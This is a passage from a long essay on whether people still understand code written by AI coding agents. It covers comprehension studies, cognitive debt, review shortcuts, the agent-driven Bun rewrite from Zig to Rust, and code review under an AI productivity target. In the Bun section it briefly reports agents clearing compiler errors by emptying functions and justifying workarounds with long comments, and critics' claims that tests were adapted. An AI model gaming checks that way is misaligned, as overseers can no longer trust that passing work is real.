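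Each student then answered 12 questions that another model had written about their program, based on their files. On some, the student had to identify which functions the program contained, or which of two equivalent snippets was in it. On others, the student saw a snippet and had to say what it was for, or what the game would do if the snippet changed. The agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions.

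That result calls for some caution because half of the questions tested memory of the code more than understanding of it, and people naturally remember what they typed. The agent users also did worse on questions about what a snippet was for, which memory alone does not explain. But there was no reliable gap on questions about what would happen if a snippet changed, which are arguably the closest to what a maintainer needs to know.

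Balepur and colleagues then gave everyone 20 minutes to extend their own game with only the chatbot to help. The students had to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and provide a reset button. The agent users did slightly better. The researchers attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out: these students started from a more complete program but understood less of it. Poor understanding therefore did little overall harm on a game this small. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the chatbot users did better, but this comparison is weaker than the main one because the tool had influenced how accurate the first version was.

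Students who reviewed the agent's edits carefully, accepting them one file at a time, averaged 78% on the questions. Those who accepted edits automatically by typing their next request averaged 62%. There were only seven students in the first group and six in the second. The careful reviewers had also known more about web programming beforehand, but their average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

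In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming built better games, while nearly everyone in the agent group built a good one. Among the agent users, only their answers to the questions distinguished those who knew more from those who knew less. A teacher or manager can therefore no longer infer much from a working program about what its author understands. The agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

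Both experiments used short tasks and models that were old by 2026. A more capable agent would presumably leave people fewer errors to fix, and so fewer chances to learn how the code works, but neither experiment tested this.

### When a team loses track

Naur thought the theory of a program is lost when its team breaks up. Margaret-Anne Storey describes a student team that lost it while still together. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she recalls that by the seventh or eighth week the students could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

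Storey calls this loss cognitive debt. It lies in the people rather than the code, unlike technical debt, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is tidy. The symptoms she lists include loss of confidence when making changes, slower onboarding of new colleagues, and stress.

The term "cognitive debt" was already in use when Storey wrote about it, and she described it as "gaining traction recently". The MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) had used it in its subtitle for what individuals lose by writing essays with an AI assistant. Storey applies it to knowledge that a group has to share.

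A single student team is weak evidence, since students also got lost in their own projects before they had AI. But Willison, an experienced programmer, reports something similar from his own work. He had been prompting a model to write whole features without reviewing the code, which he says worked surprisingly well. But he no longer clearly understood what his projects could do, and eventually he could not confidently decide what to build next.

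Professional developers sometimes accept this loss knowingly. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. All 20 built software engineering agents for a living, and 18 also used such agents in their daily work. The researchers grouped the responses into themes, sent a draft to 15 of the interviewees, and then surveyed another 80 practitioners about the main findings.

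One interviewee said that a colleague's weekly changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. Another, with over 16 years in the industry, had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines in six months without writing any of them. This developer described running the code, moving on if it worked, and later having no idea where to begin when it needed restructuring. A third compared a known problem in the generated code to a landmine, but had deadlines to meet.

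Lyu and colleagues define comprehension debt as accepting code before anyone can explain, change and maintain it safely. They use the term only when developers know what they are putting off. Storey's students, by contrast, seem to have discovered their problem only when they could no longer make changes.

The interviewees handled comprehension debt in two main ways. Some handed bugs back to an agent and relied on regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Only 54% of the survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. Others favoured keeping the requirements and tests and regenerating the code when necessary, which 67% rated effective. The interviews cannot show how common comprehension debt is, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. But the interviewees build coding agents and have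 an incentive to speak well of them, which makes their admissions more credible.

### Reviewing the same code again

Developers who do want to understand the code face repeated work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

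Two of them felt they had to review all the code again after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem might also change other places, sometimes for no good reason. A developer who read a 500-line change and then reread all of it after each of three corrections would read 2,000 lines. This would take nearly four hours at the 520 lines an hour that Baum and colleagues measured for their more complex large change.

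Other participants said they were slow to understand code they had not written. One spent a lot of time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

Some developers still read everything. One approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues made decisions that relied on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts that the participants used when reviewing:

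- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with a language or library they did not know.

Each of these saves time, and the researchers regard them as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone can check in full. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory seems the riskiest, because reviewers then check less carefully where they are least able to spot an error. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they all "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer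 is correct, but two models can make the same mistake if they learned from similar code.

### Readable lines and unexplained systems

There is good evidence that agents mostly write code that is easy to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) covers 591 pull requests, or proposed changes to a codebase, that three agents (Copilot, Cursor and Devin) wrote and 145 Python projects merged. The researchers used a program that rates each Python construct from A1 to C2, like the levels for learners of a foreign language. A simple "if" statement is A1, and a metaclass, an advanced feature that many programmers never use, is C2.

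The program could process 524 of the pull requests. Just over 90% of the constructs the agents added were at the two lowest levels, and fewer than 2% were at the two highest. In the 39 projects where both agents and people had contributed, more than 88% of each group's constructs were basic. Temkulkiat and colleagues conclude that an agent's code may be no harder to maintain than a person's, except in some pull requests with unusually many advanced constructs.

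Their sample somewhat favours readable code, because it includes only changes that a project had accepted. It also leaves out Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two popular agents whose work appears under their users' names. A larger limitation is that the levels measure the code's vocabulary but not how its parts depend on one another. Even a simple line can mislead programmers, as Letovsky and Soloway found with one that only set a variable to zero.

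Suppose an agent writes these two functions for an online shop:

```
def price_to_pay(order):
    return order.total - order.discount

def delivery_fee(order):
    if order.total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A beginner can read both functions. A customer who buys $55 of goods with a $10 discount pays $45 and gets free delivery, because the second function ignores the discount. The code would be the same whether the shop wanted this or someone asked for free delivery on orders over $50 and nobody considered discounts.

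Suppose a developer later asks for totals to have the discount already subtracted. An agent changes how the shop stores totals and removes the subtraction from the first function, so customers still pay the right price for their goods. The second function is unchanged, but the same customer now pays $5 for delivery. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know both that the delivery rule used the old meaning of "total" and what the shop intended, and a large system contains thousands of such decisions.

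Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described other ways that code can become hard to follow, even when it uses no advanced Python. They said agents tended to add conditions to existing functions that they should have reorganised. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. The old version was still there, so readers had to understand both.

Comments do not necessarily make a model's code understandable. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users whose code was shorter and had a smaller proportion of comments understood it better. One student said that comments helped them find where to add a feature, but that the code as a whole was still hard to understand without reviewing all of it.

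*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that challenges the worry about maintenance more directly. Borg and colleagues found no maintainability penalty for developers who worked on code that other people had written with AI assistance. This is reassuring about the code itself. But a developer who takes over someone else's program starts without its theory, whether or not the original developer used AI. The experiment therefore does not measure what the original developers failed to learn, or what happens when a newcomer has a question they cannot answer.

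### Whether the loss matters

Storey thinks that shared understanding may become the bottleneck as AI removes technical obstacles. The software researcher Geoffrey Litt likewise thinks that people need to understand a system to steer the work on it. The engineer Vivek Haldar instead treats the loss of understanding as leverage. One argument for his view is that someone who does not have to follow every line can direct far more work than they could write, as the head of a large organisation does.

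Some of the evidence in this section is less relevant to that argument than it seems. Shen and Tamkin took the assistant away before their quiz, and Balepur and colleagues replaced the agent with a chatbot before the students extended their games. Someone who expects always to have an agent can reply that neither test resembles their work. They need to be able to decide what the agent should do next and notice when it has done something wrong. Willison's experience is more relevant, because he had his agents throughout and still lost confidence in his decisions, though he is only one person describing personal projects.

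A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described the conditions under which people could stop reading code and treat it as a black box. They would have to write or review all the tests, take full responsibility for them, and make sure the requirements captured everything the product's designers wanted. People would still need to understand in detail what the system should do, but not how it does it.

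That would be a real saving, but the condition is hard to meet. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Some tests were out of date or incomplete, and passing them was little evidence that the code was secure or easy to change. In the online shop example, a test would catch the new delivery charge only if someone had thought to combine a discount with an order just over $50.

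Some developers object that cognitive debt is only a new name for poor engineering, and that teams with clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation would avoid it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that agents make it easy to add to a system while people take as long as ever to understand the additions, so even a disciplined team has to slow down deliberately. Her readers reported mostly familiar remedies, such as writing tests that record the intention behind the code and keeping design documents up to date. Some also use AI to explain the code or keep track of its dependencies.

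How much the loss matters therefore depends on what the program is for. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype, which seems harmless. Leverage is a much weaker argument for a system that people will depend on and keep changing for years, unless its owners have some other way of knowing what it does.

### The comparison with compilers

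Programmers already rely on a great deal of code they never read. Very few people, for instance, look at the machine instructions a compiler produces. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues recalled that programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, and predicted that attitudes to AI would change in the same way. The comparison shows that unread code is not dangerous in itself, but programmers came to trust compilers because of properties that coding agents mostly lack.

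The most important difference is that a compiler's input is precise. A programming language has rules that determine what each statement means, so a programmer can work out what a program will do from the source code alone. The compiler may choose among many sequences of machine instructions, but they must all produce the behaviour defined by the source code. A request in English leaves much of the behaviour open. For example, "Free delivery on orders over $50" does not specify how discounts affect the threshold, so an agent has to decide. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had trouble judging how much to spell out, and one found it necessary to specify Python even when that seemed obvious.

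Compilation is also repeatable, because the same compiler normally produces equivalent instructions from the same source code and settings. An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues could run the same agent twice, with the same model and the same versions of everything else, and get different scores. Companies that supply models also update them, which can change how an agent behaves even when its users have changed nothing. Even if a model gave the same answer every time, an imprecise request would still leave the treatment of discounts up to the model, and its users might not know how the code treated them.

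People also find errors in the two differently. Compilers have bugs, but thousands of people use the same compiler on different programs, and a bug that one of them reports can be fixed for everyone. An agent's program is usually new, and its first users may be the only people who ever test it.

Programmers who use a compiler keep and edit the source code, and they can regenerate the machine code from it. People who use a coding agent often discard the request and make later changes to the generated program, so they have to maintain code they have not read.

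Keeping the requirements and tests and regenerating the code, as proposed, would make the comparison more accurate. Some teams have started in this direction. One interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that the written specification for an agent has to be stored and versioned along with the code. But if the requirements are incomplete, the gaps can be filled differently each time the code is regenerated, and the online shop's delivery charges might change overnight. Complete requirements would need to be nearly as detailed as a program, and someone would have to write and understand them.

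Coding agents are most like compilers when they translate an existing program from one programming language into another. The old program precisely specifies what the new one must do, and developers can run both and compare the results.

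## The million-line rewrite of Bun, May 2026

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used coding agents to translate Bun, which he had created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for release. The agents started from 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and over 11 days they made 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes). The final change added 1,009,272 lines.

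Sumner wrote the main account of this work, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). In it he discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Bun, so the company gains if the rewrite impresses people. But Bun's code and its history are public, and outsiders have checked some of his claims.

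Sumner changed languages because of memory errors. A program has to reserve memory for its data and release it when it is done with the data. JavaScript does this automatically, while in Zig the programmer writes each release by hand. Bun mixes the two approaches, which Sumner describes as a major source of crashes and leaks. If Bun never releases some memory, the leak slowly uses up the machine's memory. If Bun releases memory too early, it may later read whatever has replaced the data, an error called use-after-free. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it or release it twice, which are more dangerous mistakes than leaks.

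### From the porting guide to the merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Sumner decided that the Rust should imitate the Zig as closely as possible and that improvements could wait. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that eight agents checked the porting rules, each for a kind of failure that Sumner expected from experience.

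The next step was to build a table of memory lifetimes, the periods during which a program may still need each piece of memory. Much of the Zig code left lifetimes implicit, but the Rust compiler requires this information. Agents traced how Bun used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each. Two more agents looked for faults in each proposal. Others then compared the table with the guide, and Sumner read over the material himself.

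Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. In his account, one agent translated each file, two compared the translation with the original and the rules, and a fourth made corrections. Anthropic describes a different trial, in which one agent translated the three files using the guide, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. Anthropic credits Sumner with catching two critical issues at this stage, before they could spread to the other files.

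The first attempt at the full translation went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that hid or discarded the others' work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands, then split the work across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. The agents were also told not to run the compiler, because it was too slow. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two model reviewers checked every line, and other agents applied the corrections. Sumner writes that at the end of this stage "absolutely none of it worked yet."

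Sumner also wanted to split the Rust into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Removing circular dependencies between packages exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. A script sorted the errors by package, and the agents worked through them. Some agents removed errors by emptying the functions that caused them. Some also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Both habits stopped within hours.

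The agents then got Bun to start, to run its individual commands, and finally to pass its tests. When they first ran the full test suite on the project's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. By 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the project checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands on his own machine and merged the change. He writes that he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite, but not yet to release it.

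His account also gives a rough picture of how he divided the reading with the models.

| Stage | What Sumner read or checked | What models read |
|---|---|---|
| Porting guide | Developed it in conversation and read it over | Checked it for expected failures |
| Table of lifetimes | Read it over | Every field in the code, and every proposed lifetime |
| Trial on three files | Caught two critical issues, according to Anthropic | All three translations |
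| Translation | The agents' output, and "a lot of the code" beside the Zig | Every line, by two reviewers |
| Compiler errors | The agents' output | Every error and every fix |
| Tests and merge | Whether the tests ran, and some commands by hand | Every failure and every fix |

### The time it would take to read

Sumner does not give a figure for "a lot", but reading speed limits how much it could be. A person reading 400 lines an hour, somewhat slower than the 520 that Baum and colleagues measured, would need about 2,500 hours to read the 1,009,272 added lines, or 63 weeks of 40 hours. At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or 78,000 an hour, which would take the same person 195 hours to read.

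Sumner's published hourly log shows that commits on 4 May alone added almost 800,000 lines, including lines that agents later rewrote. Reading that day's output would take about 2,000 hours.

If Sumner had read for ten hours on each of the 11 days, he could have covered 44,000 lines, or about 4 per cent of the code. He may have read faster because he knew the Zig original, but even reading three times as fast, he would have covered only 13 per cent. He also had less time than that, because he was supervising the agents. Models must therefore have been the only readers of most of the code when he merged it.

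A team could have read the rest after the merge. Bun's developers did not publish a stable Rust version until 20 August, 14 weeks later, and five people reading full time could have finished by then. Dividing the work would have been safer than usual, because each reader could have compared a Rust file with its Zig original without understanding the whole of Bun. But the agents kept changing the code, so the readers would have fallen behind again. Sumner does not report any such reading, and justifies the merge by pointing to tests, model reviewers, and corrections to the process that generates the code.

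### The test suite and a regression it missed

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Each test is a program that runs on Bun and compares the actual result with the expected one, so the same tests work whichever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 calls to the function that does this comparison. The call totals for macOS and Windows were also above a million. A comparison that runs a hundred times in a loop presumably counts as a hundred calls, so the suite covers fewer than a million separate behaviours.

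According to Sumner, nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the developers of adapting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since editing a test is neither skipping nor deleting it, and some edits may have been reasonable. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because reading it should have used up too much memory. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory and could read the file. Deciding whether the program or the test is wrong in such a case requires knowing what the test was for.

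Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that the rewrite broke, and reports that the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Each line checks that a result is what the programmer expected. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so Bun always runs `insertStale` to get the value it passes to `assert`. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in a debug build, a version for developers with extra checks. In the release build that users get, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`.

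That call added a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. Without the call, some pages that used React, a popular library for building interfaces, failed with an error when the server tried to update them.

A test on a debug build could not have found the problem, because the line still worked there. A test on a release build would have found it only if it combined React, a particular way of serving pages and an update at the wrong moment. All the tests passed before the merge, so evidently none checked that combination in a release build.

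Sumner attributes most of the 19 regressions to code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently. One regression affected a command that lists packages to update, which printed the name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". In Zig, Bun replaced the colour codes in a message before inserting the package name. The Rust function received the message with the name already inserted, treated part of it as a colour code, and left the extra "r" behind.

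A person could have found one of the other regressions by reading the code. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version made room for 2,048 in each. In the Rust version, an agent wrote 64, with a comment saying this was a stand-in until a later phase. The number was still there after the merge. It cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Few test suites include a project that large, but anyone who read the comment would have known that the work was unfinished. By contrast, many readers would have accepted the `debug_assert!` line, but the right test would have failed at once.

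### Reviewers that saw only the diff

The model reviewers were separate sessions of Claude. Sumner says each reviewer received only the diff, the lines a change adds and removes, and was told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. Human authors, he says, want to get their work merged and may overlook its faults. He thinks a model that has just written some code has a similar bias. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning, so they at least could not be persuaded by it.

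One of the bugs they caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. On Windows, Bun uses a C library called libuv for this. The agent had written, in simplified form:

```
pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
```

The library does not finish closing the pipe immediately. It keeps the pipe's address, returns to it a moment later, and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which releases the memory. But the variable `pipe` owned that memory, so Rust released it automatically as soon as the surrounding block of code ended. The library would then have used memory that Bun had already released, and `on_pipe_close` would have released it again. The correction tells Rust to leave the memory alone:

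```
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)
```

The faulty version compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with an address. The line looks fine to a reader who doesn't know how libuv closes a pipe. The reviewer did not need to learn how from Bun's code, because libuv is widely used and a model can learn about it in training.

A diff is much less useful for checking a rule that exists only inside Bun. A reviewer with only the diff could not tell if a distant function relied on the old behaviour. Sumner's reviewers apparently sometimes had more than the diff, since he also writes that they compared translations with the Zig originals and checked them against the guide and the table.

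Sumner shows three bugs that the reviewers caught and says there were many more. Outsiders can look them up because the commit messages credit the reviews. But he chose the three examples, and he does not say how many bugs the reviewers missed or how often they objected to correct code. The reviewers and the tests both missed all 19 regressions. Controlled experiments with planted bugs are a better way to measure how good such reviewers are.

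### Correcting the process

When agents made a mistake, Sumner usually changed their instructions and had them redo the faulty code. Anthropic calls this the core insight of its migrations. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake in different files, its guide recommends adding a sentence to the rules and regenerating those files. Someone correcting the files by hand would have to find every copy of the mistake, and agents might still repeat it in the next file.

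This also reduces what a person has to understand. Sumner could know the porting rules thoroughly, because they fit in a document he had helped write. He could then look for patterns in what the agents and reviewers reported. The rule against long justifications, for example, applied to every package, so he did not need to find each bad workaround himself.

The method depends on somebody noticing a pattern, so it is weakest for mistakes that happen once. The stand-in value of 64 was one line in one file. A rule to list every stand-in before the merge would have caught it, but someone would have had to think of that rule. Anthropic's guide does recommend that agents mark anything they cannot translate confidently, so others can return to it. Regenerating a file can also introduce new errors, so the tests and reviewers are still needed after each correction.

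### The objection that nobody had read it

The best-known critic of the rewrite is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He had fallen out with Sumner well before the rewrite and writes with open hostility, but his main technical point does not depend on their history. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be relied on to check a million unreviewed lines of Rust.

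The old bugs show that the test suite had gaps. Several occurred only with unusual timing, such as when a program closed a data stream while Bun was still writing to it. A translation could introduce new errors in the same places and still pass every test. The regressions show that this happened at least 19 times.

But the tests for a port don't have to show as much as Kelley's question suggests. They have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, which is easier than showing that either is correct. If an old bug survives the translation, users are no worse off. Sumner also relied on the compiler to catch memory errors, which was largely why he moved to Rust.

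The compiler's protection also has gaps. Programmers can mark a block of Rust as `unsafe`, which allows operations the compiler cannot check, and Bun needs such blocks to work with its C and C++ libraries. In July, Sumner counted about 27,000 lines in these blocks, out of roughly 780,000. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number of blocks as a sign that the rewrite did not deliver the promised safety. That seems too strong, because most of the code is outside the blocks and 78 per cent of them are one line long. A person could check 27,000 lines in about 70 hours at the assumed rate, although deciding whether an unsafe line is correct often means reading the code around it.

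Kelley's word "unreviewed" is also not quite fair, since models had reviewed every line and Sumner had read some of the code. It is accurate if it means that no person had read most of the code. Piirainen, who had used Bun for years, describes the rewrite as a test of whether agents can take over a production codebase while a human mostly directs them rather than reading the code.

Kelley argues that developers remove bugs mainly by spending time on them, in any language. He cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as a project that did so. He also disputes Sumner's claim that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, running it on automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Kelley recalls the team telling him it was not fuzzing anything.

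Other programmers defended the procedure. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) cites the guide, the trial, the reviewers and the tests as evidence of serious engineering. The procedure was certainly more careful than asking a model for a rewrite and accepting the result unchecked. But a careful procedure can still produce faulty code, so Bun's behavior after the rewrite is a better answer to the objection.

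### Whether the team could still maintain Bun

Before Kelley published his criticism, Sumner had addressed the related worry that code nobody has read might be impossible to maintain, even if it works. He argues that this does not apply to Bun because the port kept the old architecture, so anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. The functions do the same jobs in the same order, often with the same comments, and he reports that the team finds the new code very similar to the old.

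In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program, because the reasons behind the Zig code still apply to the Rust code. When something fails, a developer knows where to look and what the code there is meant to do. The team is in a much better position than the student team Storey described, whose members could not explain their own design.

His argument is weaker for the details of Rust. By his own account, most of the regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently, and a developer who relies on knowing the Zig is especially likely to misread them. Keeping the architecture also preserved its faults. For example, the agents copied an old bug that went one place past the end of a list. The Zig version could have overwritten other memory there, while the Rust version stopped with an error.

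The Rust code will also come to resemble the Zig version less. Sumner plans to rewrite it gradually in a style more natural to Rust, and agents now make most of the changes. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account, robobun, and 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude. The team's knowledge of the Zig version will not cover code that agents add later, so the team will understand that code only if people keep up with the additions.

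### How Bun has done since the merge

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, more than two months before its stable release. Sumner reports that startup was 10 per cent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) searched his installed copy and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files. He could confirm that Anthropic was shipping the rewrite, but not how well it worked for users.

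Agents kept checking the code after the merge. By 8 July they had completed 11 rounds of security review, and the team had started fuzzing every parser in Bun. The parsers, which read code and data files, had run 100 billion times on generated inputs. The fuzzing led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

The stable release took much longer than planned. Sumner had announced it for 7 July and then postponed it several times. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that robobun's open pull requests had grown from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. He objected to people treating the rewrite as something agents had finished in 11 days for $165,000, and noted that the Bun team had never claimed this. The $165,000 is Sumner's estimate of what the model use before the merge would cost at public prices. By mid-August Piirainen counted over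 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors.

Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3.0 and a drop in Claude Code's typical processor use in production from 5.8 to 2.5 per cent. These are Bun's own figures. The team attributes the lower processor use largely to changes in how Bun manages memory, and it might have been able to make those changes in Zig. Kelley raised the same objection to Sumner's claims about smaller files.

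The latest evidence comes from Trigger.dev, a company outside Anthropic that runs background tasks for its customers. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced on 30 October that the company's new runtime uses Bun 1.4.4 for both customers' code and its own. That version includes fixes from security advisories that Bun issued in October. At least two of the fixes concern a decompression component and a list of trusted certificates, so they are not clearly evidence about the quality of the translation.

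Five months after the merge, many people were using code that hardly anyone had read in full, and it worked well enough for two companies to build products on it. The number of errors the rewrite caused is less certain, because the 19 regressions are those Sumner knew about in early July, and the later totals of fixed issues mix old bugs with new ones.

### What made the port easier to check

Because the Bun rewrite was a port, the old program served as the specification, even for behaviour nobody had thought about. For instance, Bun's Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the first Rust version crashed on it. The team only had to look at the Zig code to know which behaviour to restore. An agent translating the online shop could likewise look up how the old code treated discounts instead of guessing.

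Anthropic gives this as one reason for giving migrations to agents. It also cites the fact that tests determine whether the result is right and that agents can work on thousands of files at once. It advises first checking that the old program passes the tests and that a deliberately broken one fails them.

Bun was a favourable case even among ports. Most projects' tests are written in the same language as the program, and many call internal functions that won't exist after the translation. Bun had tens of thousands of tests that avoided this problem. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun, so he could judge whether the porting rules made sense.

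Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had fewer tests when he moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran the old and new versions through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. Claude later designed more tests, ran them on four consecutive nights, and fixed what failed. The new tests revealed small problems that the seven scenarios would not have.

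Sumner no longer treats a passing test suite as sufficient for every port. Bun's release of 10 October added a tool, translated from one by Microsoft, that checks TypeScript programs for certain errors. It passed all 51,210 checks in the official suite, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that "conformance tests aren't enough" for something so complex. The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran both tools on them, requiring every error to match in file, line, column and error code. Developers can make that comparison only when they have an older program they trust.

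## Code review at a company that doubled its output with AI

Most software changes are not ports, so developers have no older program to compare the new code with. Companies usually rely on code review instead. One company's records show what happened to code review when its developers began submitting about twice as many changes.

### What code review is for

Programmers review each other's code mainly to find defects, but also to learn how their system is changing. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, examined both purposes at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 code reviewers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason.

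Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small errors in logic, such as a case the author had overlooked. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code. These are shares of comments, so they don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. The interviewees explained why deep problems are hard to find. Their main difficulty was understanding the change, and the surveyed programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review. Nine in ten took longer to review files they didn't know.

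Few programmers said spreading knowledge was their main reason for reviewing, but all except one of the interviewees mentioned it without being asked. Authors learn from their reviewers, and reviewers learn about parts of the system they did not write. One manager used reviews to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. Some authors added a team mailing list to a review so everyone would hear about the change. In Naur's terms, review helps spread the theory of a program beyond the people who wrote each part.

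*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites a Microsoft paper that went further than Bacchelli and Bird. The Microsoft paper concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors in logic, and that their main value is in spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If so, a company that hands review to machines may lose little protection against deep errors, but it would lose one of the main ways its developers learn about each other's work, because an automated reviewer can find a fault without any colleague reading the code.

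### A target of twice as many pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and set no limit on their use. Its records from January 2024 to April 2026 cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

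The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because the target itself might have changed how people worked. Comparing developers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because early users were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools.

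He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. The researchers then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among developers at the company whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while the comparison group's output rises by 10%. The developer's output has grown about 18% more than the group's (1.3 divided by 1.1), and only that 18% counts as an effect of AI. Anything that affects everyone equally in the same month, such as a new target or a holiday, cancels out. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could make this comparison at many points in time. Economists call the method staggered difference-in-differences.

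By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a total gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The raw doubling is larger because it includes changes that affected the whole company. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compared each developer only with people who had not yet started, gave smaller average gains that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

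The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target that counts pull requests gives them a reason to. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output. Reviewers therefore had more and larger pull requests to handle.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

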